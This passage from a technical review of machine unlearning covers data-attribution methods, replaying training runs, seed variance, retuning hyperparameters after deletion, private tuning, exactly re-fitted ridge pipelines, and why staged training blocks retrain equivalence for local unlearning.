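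### Following the training run

Other methods estimate the effect of deletion by differentiating through the training steps themselves. Suppose we slightly reduce the weight of example z in the loss. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, track the resulting shift r in the model's parameters from one step to the next:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) · rₜ + (η/B) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ).

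Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the curvature of the current batch's loss. The last term appears only when z is in the batch. The calculation doesn't require training to reach a minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, it approaches influence functions as training gets longer, even if the loss is not convex.

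*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) starts from the final loss on one test input and works backwards through the whole of training to compute the derivative of that loss with respect to the weight of every training example. This derivative is called a metagradient. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) supplied the algorithm and applied it to models with up to two billion parameters. To predict the effect of deleting a set of examples, MAGIC adds up their individual effects.

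Ilyas and Engstrom checked the predictions by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining with the same initial weights and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Predicting the losses for each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

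In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retested MAGIC on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and found correlations of 0.91 for removing 1% of the data and 0.78 for removing 5%. For a small language model, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases, although they attributed only the fine-tuning data. They also developed a method that needs 100 backward passes instead of 500 to cover 500 test inputs. Its correlations for removing 1% were 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model.

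These results come from random deletions, which suit a method that adds up individual effects. Deletion requests often cover related records, such as every photograph of one person. MAGIC would fail on two copies of the mislabelled cat, because their separate effects are close to zero and so is the sum. Similarly, if training runs to the end in the two-weight example, the solution stays at (3, −1) as long as the second example has any weight, and changes only when that weight is exactly zero. MAGIC also needs a training procedure whose results change smoothly with the data weights, which is not true of some standard procedures. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps first, but the method then cannot account for the data used in those steps.

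*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) drops the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up. Gunn's method computes higher-order derivatives in random directions during training, then uses them to predict what the model would output without a given set of examples. The developer can make the error as small as they like, but the computation and storage needed grow with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 times the original training computation and the storage of 100 models. The proof assumes that higher-order effects shrink quickly, which Gunn has checked only on a tiny language model.

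All of these methods predict outputs but do not produce an unlearned model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) produces one by fine-tuning the original model until its outputs match the predicted ones. The predictions also provide a target loss for each example in the forget set, which the common heuristic of raising the loss on that set lacks.

### Three versions of the retrained model

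Ilyas and Engstrom, Chen and colleagues, and Gunn all fix the seed. If f is a model's output after retraining and g is a prediction of it, the expected squared error over seeds is

(g − E[f])² + Var[f].

No choice of g can reduce the variance term. Fixing the seed makes it zero, but also changes the target from what training without F usually produces to what this particular run would have produced without F. A developer can choose from at least three targets: the distribution of retrained models over seeds, a replay of the original run without F, or any single retrained model.

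The definitions of exact and certified unlearning use the distribution of retrained models over random seeds as the reference. This suits a promise about a procedure that will handle many people's requests. It also suits privacy, because random variation between models helps to hide whether someone's data was used. The developer has to log the retained data, the code, the settings and the way seeds are drawn, but not the original seed. Estimating the distribution means training many models and comparing more than their averages. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three widely used influence scores are inconsistent when only the order of the training data changes, so a ranking of examples by influence from one run may not describe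 the dataset.

A replay suits questions about one deployed model, such as whether a particular record caused a particular output. It changes only F, so any difference in the result must come from F. Reusing the seed is not enough to keep everything else the same, because shuffling 900 examples with seed 7 gives a different order from shuffling 1,000. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps every retained example in its original place and replaces each forgotten one with a dummy whose loss is set to zero.

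To replay training without the forgotten examples, the developer must log the order of the examples, the random seed and learning rate for each small batch, and when the optimiser updated the weights. The developer also needs a checkpoint from before the first forgotten example, and the same hardware and software. For one run of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a checkpoint. After 5% of the examples were deleted, the replay matched a separate reference run in all 2,775,208,960 values. All of Abdullah X's runs used a single graphics processor and started from public pretrained models, so the replay does not cover pretraining data.

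With a smaller model, Abdullah X tried two other ways to train on the same retained data. One dropped the forgotten examples from their batches, and the other repacked the remaining examples into full batches. Both produced weights that differed from the replay's for all four forget sets tested. The experiment does not show whether the models behaved differently.

Replay saves little time when the forgotten examples are scattered through the run. If a run uses m forgotten examples once each at random points, the developer must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. With 5% of the examples removed, the replay of the large model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

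A model close to the replay can still reveal a deleted example. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) considers an observer who knows the training set and the batch order, and can therefore run the training with and without an example to see which result matches. For logistic regression, this observer was 97% accurate about examples from the fifth pass through the data, even after 95 passes, so later training on other data did not hide them. The log that makes a replay possible would help such an observer, and its list of identifiers may reveal whose data the developer deleted.

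The remaining target, any single retrained model, suits a developer who can retrain once. A fresh run with a new random seed is a fair draw from the distribution over seeds, provided the developer records the seed and picks it without looking at the results. For approximate methods, this target is too easy to meet, as is Cao and Yang's completeness. In the two-weight example, retraining from random initial weights can end arbitrarily close to (3, −1), so the original model would pass as a retrained one.

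### Does the counterfactual run keep its epochs or its steps?

Even with the seed settled, the developer has to decide how long the counterfactual run should be. Suppose the original run used 1,000 examples in batches of 10 for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. That makes 1,000 steps. Without 100 of the examples, there are at least three reasonable versions:

| Counterfactual run | Steps | Uses of each retained example | Examples per batch |
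|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10 epochs and refill the batches | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep 1,000 steps and refill the batches | 1,000 | 11.1 on average | 10 |
| Keep the original batches, with gaps | 1,000 | 10 | 9 on average |

Settings of 10 epochs and 1,000 steps can describe the same original run, but they lead to different retraining runs once data is deleted, because 10 epochs over a smaller dataset take fewer steps. Keeping "the same hyperparameters" doesn't specify which setting to use. Mu and Klabjan's guarantee for rewinding compares runs with equal numbers of steps, so it covers the 1,000-step version.

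The number of retraining steps matters when training stops early. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each step closes 0.2% of the remaining distance to the loss minimum. With the full data, the minimum is at 1, and 1,000 steps take the weight to 0.865. Without the 100 deleted examples, the minimum is at 1.01, and the weight reaches 0.874 after 1,000 steps but only 0.843 after 900. Deleting the examples therefore raises the weight if retraining runs for 1,000 steps and lowers it if retraining runs for 900. If each step closed 2% of the distance, all three runs would practically reach their minima, and the choice between 1,000 and 900 steps would not matter.

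A developer who keeps 10 epochs must also choose how to handle the learning rate. If it was set to fall linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, it will still be at 10% of its starting value after 900. The developer can either stop there or compress the schedule into 900 steps.

Keeping the original batches avoids that question but raises others. If the training code averages the loss over a batch, removing one of ten examples makes each of the other nine count 10/9 as much. If the code adds up the losses, as Abdullah X's does, the other nine count the same as before. A batch may also lose all its examples, for instance when they came from one source and the developer never shuffled the data. Abdullah X skips the update in that case. Running the update with a zero gradient would produce a different target model, since weight decay and the optimiser's running averages can change the weights even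 without data.

All of this assumes the planned training length is fixed. If the developer decided when to stop by checking validation loss, a run without the forgotten data might have stopped at a different step.

### How much do results vary between seeds?

Researchers often test an unlearning method by running it several times on a single trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. This let them separate the variance due to the training seed, σ²ₜ, from the variance due to randomness in unlearning, σ²ᵤ. If a researcher trains I models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of the average result is

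(1/I) · (σ²ₜ + σ²ᵤ/J).

Repeating unlearning on one trained model reduces only the variance that comes from unlearning. For UNSIR, a method that first damages the model and then repairs it, the variance in accuracy on a forgotten class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. The mean accuracy over ten unlearning runs on one model would therefore have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten models.

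The problem is worst for deterministic methods, which researchers usually run only once. A deterministic version of Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, had an average variance of 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 points), all of it from the training seed. Some other methods hardly varied on the forgotten class.

Retraining usually varied less across seeds than the unlearning methods did, so the randomness of training alone does not explain their instability. This comparison is less informative on the forgotten class, though, because a retrained model has never seen that class and will almost never predict it, whatever the seed.

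*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) also removed random examples, where retrained models can differ more. It used photographs of 105 celebrities and deleted 0.1% of the photographs, about 18, in ten runs. One method trained a ResNet18 to give the forgotten pictures random labels. The model's accuracy on those pictures was 48.89 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34.03 points between runs, so on average the method made the model forget far more than retraining would. When the same method removed a whole celebrity, the difference from retraining was 0.00 ± 0.00.

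The spread of 34.03 combines four sources of variation: the initial weights, the order of the data, the choice of pictures to forget and the randomness of the unlearning method. With so few pictures, each one counts for 5.6 points. If the pictures were independent, counting noise alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 17 points, which is too small to explain the whole spread.

A single unusual run can also make the figure after the ± large. Fine-tuning the ResNet18 on the retained pictures gave a difference of −2.60 ± 15.25 points on ordinary test photographs. Nine runs at about +2.5 and one at about −48 would give nearly the same numbers. *SUPREME* can assign separate seeds to training, unlearning and evaluation, which would help separate these causes. In this experiment, however, Andreou and colleagues used one seed for all three stages of each run.

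## Should choices tuned on the deleted data be made again?

Developers usually choose a stopping point, like a learning rate or a penalty, by comparing models on validation examples. When someone later asks them to delete some of the data, they can keep the old choice or make it again. Unlearning researchers nearly always keep it. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) write in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that retraining leaves no influence of the removed data, "ignoring indirect influences such as hyper-parameters optimized prior to removal".

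### When one deletion changes the setting

Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that keeping the old choice can break an unlearning guarantee, using an example small enough to work by hand. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on a data point z is ½(z − θ)². The developer considers two values of λ, the strength of a penalty on the size of θ. The model is the average of the data if λ = 0, and 0 whatever the data if λ is infinite. Suppose there are ten data points, nine at −0.1 and one at 10.

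The developer chooses between the penalties by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of the ten points, the developer fits the model to the other nine and measures the loss on the point left out.

| | λ = 0 | λ infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Model when a point at −0.1 is left out | 1.022 | 0 |
| Loss on that point | 0.630 | 0.005 |
| Model when the point at 10 is left out | −0.1 | 0 |
| Loss on that point | 51.005 | 50 |
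| Average loss over all ten points | 5.67 | 5.00 |

The infinite penalty performs better, so the developer releases the model 0. Neither setting predicts the outlier, but with λ = 0 the outlier also raises the average to about 1, which makes the other nine predictions worse.

The person whose data point is the outlier then asks for it to be deleted. On the nine remaining points, λ = 0 gives a model of −0.1 with zero loss, while the infinite penalty gives a loss of 0.005. A developer who tunes again therefore picks λ = 0 and releases −0.1. If the developer instead takes a Newton step from the old model, it stays at 0, because an infinite penalty allows no movement. Retraining from scratch with the old λ also gives 0.

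The two answers are 0.1 apart. In the general version, n − 1 points lie at −1/n and one lies at n, and the distance between the answers is exactly 1/n. (The proposition gives the distance as o(1/n), which would mean it shrinks faster than 1/n, but the proof gives 1/n.) The noise in certified removal has to hide only the error of the removal step, which is of order 1/n² for one deletion. If that error were exactly 1/n² with n = 1,000, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.000005 would hide it at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The distance between the answers would be 0.001, about 200 times that standard deviation.

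Let λ(D) be the setting that tuning on D selects. The certificate guarantees that the unlearned model is close to a model trained on D\F with the setting λ(D), and this still holds in the example. But a full-pipeline rerun trains on D\F with the setting λ(D\F), and the certificate does not bound the distance between these two retrained models. Let S contain only the model 0. Unlearning produces the model in S with probability one and the rerun produces it with probability zero, so the first inequality of (ε, δ)-unlearning holds only if δ = 1. SISA can fail in the same way, even though it is exact for fixed settings.

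The example is slightly contrived, because the outlier moves further away as the dataset grows, and the constants in the error bound grow with it. But a deletion can change the chosen penalty even without an outlier. Take 100 points, 57 at +1 and 43 at −1, with the same two penalties. The cross-validation loss is 0.50015 for λ = 0 and 0.5 for the infinite penalty, so the model is 0. If someone deletes one of the points at −1, the loss for λ = 0 falls to 0.4985, so the rerun chooses λ = 0 and releases the new average, 0.15. With λ fixed at 0, the same deletion would move the model only from 0.14 to 0.15. For data like this, the choice changes when the average is near √(2/n), so the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

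### How much can a setting reveal?

One argument for keeping the old setting is that it holds little information about the data. A choice among k settings carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 3 bits for eight penalties and about 10 bits for 1,000 combinations of settings. If the examples are independent, the amounts that the choice reveals about each one add up to no more than this limit. With a million examples and eight penalties, the average is at most 0.000003 bits per example. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) calls hyperparameters a "narrow channel" for private information.

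But it takes only one bit to reveal whether a particular person was in the data. Someone who knows the nine points at −0.1 and the tuning procedure can see that the model is 0 and conclude that there was another point, since without it the model would have been −0.1. They can still conclude this if the deletion keeps the old λ. Papernot and Steinke show that individual outliers can noticeably shift the best settings when developers tune without privacy protection. An average over a million people doesn't protect the one person whose record decided the choice, and (ε, δ)-unlearning must hold for every dataset and every forget set.

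In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single deletion changes which of eight possible penalties is best for an image classifier, using 1,000 labelled training images and 1,000 validation images. Deleting a labelled image changed the best penalty 6% of the time when the classifier used features from a strong pretrained network, and 20% of the time when it used weak, hand-designed features. Such changes were common because the best penalty usually led the next one by a single validation image.

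Keeping the old setting rarely lowers accuracy much, because if one deletion can change the winner, the two settings already had almost equal scores. Tuning again can take a lot of compute. With eight settings and ten-fold cross-validation, a developer trains 80 models to make the choice and one more to release. In a neural network, the winner may also change because of a different training seed, so a different winner after one round of retuning does not show that the deleted data had influenced the choice.

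Making these choices again matters more when the deleted data was wrong or malicious, as with the features that an attacker helped choose for Zozzle. In the first example, deleting the outlier but keeping the infinite penalty leaves the nine good points with no effect on the model.

Large deletions raise a different problem, because the best settings for the retained data may be quite different. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied this when comparing training datasets for language models. Data teams commonly train a small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings and keep the dataset that gives the best model. The team that trains the final model then tunes the settings for that dataset. OpenAI, for example, chose the batch size of GPT-3 using a statistic that depends on the data. Wang and colleagues argue that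 a comparison should therefore give each dataset its own best settings:

best dataset = the Dᵢ with the lowest value of min over λ of [validation loss of the model trained on Dᵢ with λ].

They compared DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a version they had deduplicated more strictly. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on each, using two similar learning rates. DCLM gave the better model at the lower rate, but the stricter version did at the higher one.

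They explain such reversals by looking at one training step with learning rate η. The validation loss falls by roughly aη − bη², where a measures how well the training gradient points towards lower validation loss and b measures the effect of curvature. Suppose a = 1 and b = 4 for one dataset, and a = 0.8 and b = 1 for another. The first dataset looks better at η = 0.01, where the improvements are 0.0096 and 0.0079, but the second looks better at η = 0.1, where they are 0.06 and 0.07.

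The same argument applies to the full dataset and the retain set. If a developer removes a whole source of text and retrains with the old learning rate, the result may be worse than the model they would have built without ever having that source. A comparison with that retrained model would then overstate how much the source had contributed. The datasets in this study differ far more than the full dataset and the retain set do in a typical request from one person, so the argument applies mainly to large forget sets.

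Wang and colleagues also propose training the small models with a very low learning rate, which takes less compute than tuning for every dataset. Across 23 datasets, a rate 30 times lower than usual raised the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of fully tuned billion-parameter models to above 0.95. This test would help a developer predict whether the retained data can support a model as good as the original, but it does not provide the settings for training one.

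### Early stopping is a choice among checkpoints

A developer who uses early stopping releases the saved checkpoint with the best validation score. Suppose the checkpoints after 20 and 30 epochs both classify 901 of 1,000 validation images correctly, and the developer breaks the tie by choosing the earlier one. Then someone deletes a validation image that only the earlier checkpoint got right. The scores become 900 and 901, so a developer who reran the full pipeline would release a model trained for 30 epochs instead of 20.

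That image never appeared in the training loss, so fixed-setting retraining would reproduce the old model exactly, and a method that works with gradients on the training data would have nothing to undo. The deletion request can change the model only if the developer makes the choice again. That would be easy here because the image did not affect the checkpoints themselves. A developer who saved them only has to count the correct answers again without the image.

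If the deleted example was in the training data, every checkpoint saved after its first use also depends on it. The developer then has to repeat the training to find out where the rerun would have stopped. This is harder under the common rule of stopping when the validation loss has not improved for a fixed number of checks. If the original run stopped at 20 epochs and the rerun would continue to 30, the original run has no checkpoints for the last ten.

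Developers can reduce the dependence on any one validation example by adding noise to the decision. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, analyse a version of a classic method called AboveThreshold, which fits early stopping well. The developer sets a target number of correct validation images and raises it once by a random amount. At each checkpoint they add a fresh random amount to the number of correct images, and they release the first checkpoint that reaches the raised target. One person's image changes each count by at most one. The privacy cost of releasing checkpoint i is

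2εᵢ + ε′,

where εᵢ sets the noise on that checkpoint's score and ε′ the noise on the target. The checkpoints that failed earlier add nothing to this cost. With both values at 0.1, the total is 0.3 and each random amount averages about 9.5 images, or just under one percentage point on a validation set of 1,000. This protects the people in the validation set but not those in the training data, whose examples shaped the checkpoints.

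Stopping at the first model that is good enough is also a different task from picking the best of several. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) examines a method for selecting among models trained with every candidate setting. The method works well for picking the best model, but when it is used to decide whether a model is good enough, the ratio between its acceptance and rejection thresholds must grow with the number of settings.

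### Tuning with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy can also limit what tuning reveals about the training data. Suppose each training run is private with parameter ε, so that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If the developer trains K models with different settings and releases the best, adding up the privacy parameters in the standard way gives Kε, or 20ε for 20 settings.

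Liu and Talwar found in 2019 that a random number of runs avoids most of this cost. After each run, with a randomly chosen setting, the developer stops with probability γ. At the end they release the best model so far. Consider one possible model. Let f be the probability (strictly, the density) with which a single run produces it, and q the probability that a single run scores higher. The probability of releasing this model is then

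γ · f / (γ + (1 − γ) · q)².

Adding or removing one person's data changes f by a factor of at most e^ε. It changes the bracket by at most the same factor, and the bracket is squared, so the total factor is at most e^(3ε), however many runs the developer makes. With a fixed number of runs K, the formula is K · f · (1 − q)^(K−1). The factor 1 − q appears K − 1 times, so a small change to it compounds, and the total factor can reach e^(Kε).

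According to Ghazi and colleagues, any useful method of private tuning has a privacy loss of at least roughly 2ε, and Papernot and Steinke came arbitrarily close to that limit with a different distribution for the number of runs. They also studied the Poisson distribution, under which the developer is very unlikely to make only one or two runs, and the privacy loss grows with the logarithm of the expected number of runs. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, recommended the Poisson version for one of its test cases but called private tuning as a whole "in its infancy".

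Later work has relaxed some of the restrictions. Ghazi and colleagues allow each candidate to have its own privacy parameter εᵢ. If candidate i wins, the total privacy loss is only about 2εᵢ, even if the developer also tried less private candidates. *Revisiting Hyperparameter Tuning with Differential Privacy* (2022) proposes a guarantee for training and tuning together that does not require the trial runs to be private. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) replaces near-random search with a private estimate of which direction improves the settings, which works better when there are many settings to tune.

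Private tuning can repair a certificate for unlearning. Suppose that removing F changes the probability of choosing each λ by a factor of at most e^(ε₁), and that the removal method satisfies (ε₂, δ)-unlearning for every fixed λ. Averaging over the possible choices of λ gives

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) · Pr[full-pipeline rerun ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. The developer can keep the old λ without tuning again, because a rerun would have chosen it almost as often. The privately trained models are needed only for the choice. After choosing λ, the developer can discard them and train the released model normally.

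This approach has two drawbacks. The first is that ε₁ grows in proportion to the number of deleted examples, so a choice with an ε₁ of 0.1 for one deletion has an ε₁ of 5 for 50. The second is that the best setting for a noisy training run may be a poor one for a normal run. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' certified removal on image features, a penalty of 0.000001 gave the best accuracy without noise, but adding enough noise to certify 1,000 removals at that penalty reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The penalty that worked best under noise, 0.001, gave 94.8% accuracy.

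### Making every choice again, exactly

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a class of models for which a developer can redo the choices without rerunning the whole pipeline. They call these models "written" because formulas, not gradient descent, determine the weights. A written model has four stages:

1. Write: turn each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, using a method fixed before seeing any data. The main version uses 544 hand-designed filters that detect edges and colours, and reduces their output to 1,024 numbers by a fixed random projection.
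2. Fit: find weights W that convert features into a score for each class, using ridge regression on the labelled images.
3. Select: choose the ridge penalty λ from a fixed list by its score on a validation set.
4. Augment: let the model label a pool of unlabelled images, add them to the training data with a reduced weight, and fit again. In the experiments, this happens three times.

A person may ask for the deletion of a labelled image, a validation image or an image in the unlabelled pool.

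The fitting stage is easy to undo. Ridge regression uses the data only through two sums, G = Σφφᵀ and B = Σφyᵀ, where y marks the correct class, and the weights are W = (G + λI)⁻¹B. The developer subtracts the deleted images from both sums and solves again, much as in the first methods for unlearning. The change in the weights is

W′ − W = A′⁻¹ · Σ over z in F of w_z · φ_z · (φ_zᵀW − t_zᵀ).

Here A′ is the matrix G + λI after the deletion, including any pool images. The weight of image z in the fit is w_z, and its target is t_z. The bracket is the model's error on the deleted image, so deleting images that the model fits well changes little.

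We can check the formula on the three-point ridge example from earlier, with the total penalty now fixed at 3 regardless of dataset size. With the points (2, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 10), the weight is 50/20 = 2.5. Without (3, 10), the matrix A′ is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, and the formula gives a change of 3 · (7.5 − 10)/11 = −0.68. The new weight is 1.82, which matches the 20/11 from retraining.

The selecting and labelling stages are harder, because a small change in the weights can alter a choice completely. Checking every choice again would be exact but slow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid most of the checks by working out which choices cannot have changed.

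Write Δ for the change in the weights and ‖Δ‖ for the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The difference between two class scores for an image can change by at most √2 · ‖φ‖ · ‖Δ‖. The √2 is the length of the vector that subtracts one class from another, with one entry of 1 and one of −1. The margin of an image is the difference between its two highest scores, divided by the length of φ. If the margin is larger than

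√2 · ‖Δ‖,

the image must keep its label. Suppose ‖Δ‖ is 0.02, so the limit is about 0.028. An image with a margin of 0.15 needs no check, but an image with a margin of 0.01 does.

To choose λ again, the developer applies this rule to each candidate. Only predictions on validation images with small margins can have changed from right to wrong or back, so the developer can find each candidate's exact new accuracy by checking just those images. If the score is squared error instead of accuracy, the developer can calculate the new scores from stored sums over the validation set, without checking any images.

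Self-labelling needs more care because one changed label affects the next fit, which can change more labels. The developer therefore goes through the rounds in order. In each round, they solve for the new weights, compare them with the old weights from that round, and check only the pool images whose margins fall below the limit. They then correct the sums for any changed labels before moving to the next round. If the changes accumulate, ‖Δ‖ grows and the developer has to check more images, but they will still find every changed label.

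In the version with hand-designed features, deleting a single image changed an average of more than 600 of the 44,000 pool labels per round. A developer who subtracted the image but kept the old labels would have left its influence in those labels. With features from DINOv2, a public image network pretrained by other researchers, the average was between three and seven labels per round.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 2,400 deletion requests to these models on three image datasets and compared each result with a full rerun. In every case, the penalty and all pool labels were identical, and the weights differed only by rounding error, at most about six parts in a trillion. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle change a choice that is almost exactly tied, but none did in these tests.

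The time saved depends on which image goes. The table gives the median time per request on CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features.

| Deleted image | Check only small margins | Use stored sums but check everything | Full rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.179 s | 0.309 s | 0.976 s |
| Unlabelled pool | 0.020 s | 0.177 s | 0.971 s |
| Validation | 0.014 s | 0.006 s | 0.977 s |

Most of the gain comes from storing the sums. The margin rule helps most for pool images, and for validation images it is slower than checking everything. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, margins are smaller and more images need checking, so deleting a labelled image was only about three times faster than a rerun. For a single ridge fit on 45,000 images, without selection or self-labelling, the speed-up was 52 to 70 times. The developer also has to store the features of the pool and validation images, which took up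 to 1.14 gigabytes in these tests, and delete the requester's entries from that store.

The guarantee covers choices the pipeline makes by a fixed rule. In their first experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues multiplied the hand-designed features by a constant calculated from 2,000 training images. Deleting one of those images would have changed the constant in a full rerun, so the results were exact only if the constant was held fixed. They then recalculated the constant from images of random noise and repeated the main experiments, again with exact matches.

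The list of penalties is another fixed choice. With DINOv2 features on CIFAR-10, the best penalty was 1,000, the largest on the list. An engineer who saw this would probably add larger values and tune again. That decision would depend on the data, but no formula in the pipeline would record it or reverse it after a deletion. The theorem also keeps the data split fixed, so the remaining images stay in their original labelled, validation and pool sets.

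The largest drawback is lower accuracy. With hand-designed features, where the guarantee covers every weight, the model classified 49.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and self-labelling reduced this to 45.5%. With DINOv2 features, accuracy was 98.2%, and self-labelling raised it to 98.5%. But DINOv2 had learned those features from its own training images, and the method cannot delete any of those images. Removing one could change the features of every image in the later stages, which would make the stored sums wrong.

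## What does deletion mean when a model is trained in stages?

A language model usually goes through several training runs, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with good answers, and alignment tuning trains it on examples of behaviour the developer wants, such as refusing dangerous requests. Developers may add specialised tuning for mathematics, medicine or a company's own documents. Each stage has its own data, loss and learning-rate schedule.

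D\F lists the retained examples but not the stage or order in which the model saw them, and the order changes the model. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) trained one copy of a Llama model on solutions to coding problems in a fixed order and another on the same solutions shuffled. Both copies fitted the newest batch equally well. On solutions from earlier batches, the ordered copy's loss stopped improving and then slowly rose, while the shuffled copy's loss stayed lower.

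How much a model forgets also depends on its earlier training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) further trained an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters on another dataset and measured how much its loss changed on 50,000 of its instruction-tuning examples. The model forgot least about the examples that had already been easy to predict after pretraining.

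### Two orders, one forget set

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that staged training puts the retrained model out of reach for the methods most often used on language models. They measure the distance between an unlearned model θᵤ and a retrained model θᵣ by their predictions on m test inputs:

d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) · Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖².

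Retrain equivalence holds if this distance is at most a chosen tolerance ε. Local unlearning is any method that needs only gradients computed on the forget set, so the compute it requires does not grow with the rest of the data. The simplest example is gradient ascent, a common heuristic that raises the loss on the forget set.

Their theorem concerns linear regression in two stages. Each stage has inputs X and answers y, and finds the θ that minimises

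‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

The penalty pulls the weights towards θ_prev, the result of the previous stage, rather than towards zero as in ordinary ridge regression. A larger μ preserves more of that result.

A model with one weight can show the problem. Suppose it predicts y as θx and starts at θ = 0. Stage A has one example, (1, 8), and stage B has one example, (1, 2). With μ = 1, each stage moves the weight halfway to its example's y. The weight goes to 4 and then 3 if A comes first, and to 1 and then 4.5 if B comes first. If someone asks to delete the example in B, both models should end at 4, the result of training on A alone.

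Gradient ascent on B pushes the weight away from 2, where the loss on that example is zero. With a step size of 0.05, the distance from 2 grows by 10% at each step.

| Steps of ascent | B trained last | B trained first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 6.87 | 2.92 |
| 30 | 19.45 | 45.62 | 26.17 |

After seven steps, the model trained on B last has almost reached 4, while the model trained on B first moves away from 4 from the first step. In that model, B raised the weight from 0 to 1, and stage A then raised it past 2. Undoing B's effect now requires lowering the weight, but raising the loss on B requires increasing it.

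The general calculation is short. If the forget set has k examples with inputs X_U, one step of ascent adds (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights, where η is the step size. Subtracting one model from the other cancels y_U, so the difference Δ between their weights after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ · Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U.

In the example M is 0.1, and the gap grows as 1.5 · 1.1ᵗ. With many weights, the difference grows only in directions that the forgotten inputs span and stays constant in all others. Let P be the projection onto the growing directions. The theorem states that, after some number of steps t₀,

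d ≥ (σ² · ‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

Here d is the distance between the two unlearned models, ρ is an average growth rate for the part of Δ₀ that grows, and σ measures how strongly these directions affect predictions on the test inputs. Yu and colleagues also prove that σ and PΔ₀ are non-zero with probability one when the data comes from continuous distributions and there are at least as many test inputs as forgotten examples.

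The corollary follows from the triangle inequality. If both models are within ε of the same retrained model, they can be at most 4ε from each other. Once d exceeds 4ε, at least one is more than ε from the retrained model. In the example, if each weight may be up to 2 away from 4, then ε = 4 and the weights can differ by at most 4. Their difference exceeds 4 from step 11 onward. The theorem's bound is looser and guarantees a violation only from step 18.

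### Does the theorem survive if the order is known?

The corollary compares both models with one retrained model. A summary by the same research group, Princeton Language and Intelligence's *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, limits the impossibility to cases where the order of the stages is unknown. A developer normally knows the order and can therefore define a history-specific target, the model produced by replaying the same stages in the same order without F. The replay also requires a record of each stage's settings, including the number of epochs, the learning-rate schedule, and whether the optimiser started afresh.

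Two histories can then have different targets. Suppose stage B contains (1, 2) and (1, 5), and only (1, 2) is deleted. If B came last, the original weight is 3.67 and the target, found by replaying training without (1, 2), is 4.5. If B came first, the original weight is 5.17 and the target is 5.25. Gradient ascent can reach either target, but if each step increases the weight's distance from 2 by 1%, it takes about 41 steps when B came last and 3 when B came first. The corollary no longer rules out success for both histories, provided the developer uses the history to decide when to stop.

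Over a long run, at least one model must still miss its target, because the gap between the models grows without limit while the targets stay fixed. The exponential growth in the theorem comes mainly from gradient ascent, and it would be a problem even if every model had gone through its stages in the same order. Ascent carries even a single model away from every fixed target, unless the model already fits the forget set perfectly. In the table, the weight that starts at 3 passes its target of 4 and reaches 19.45.

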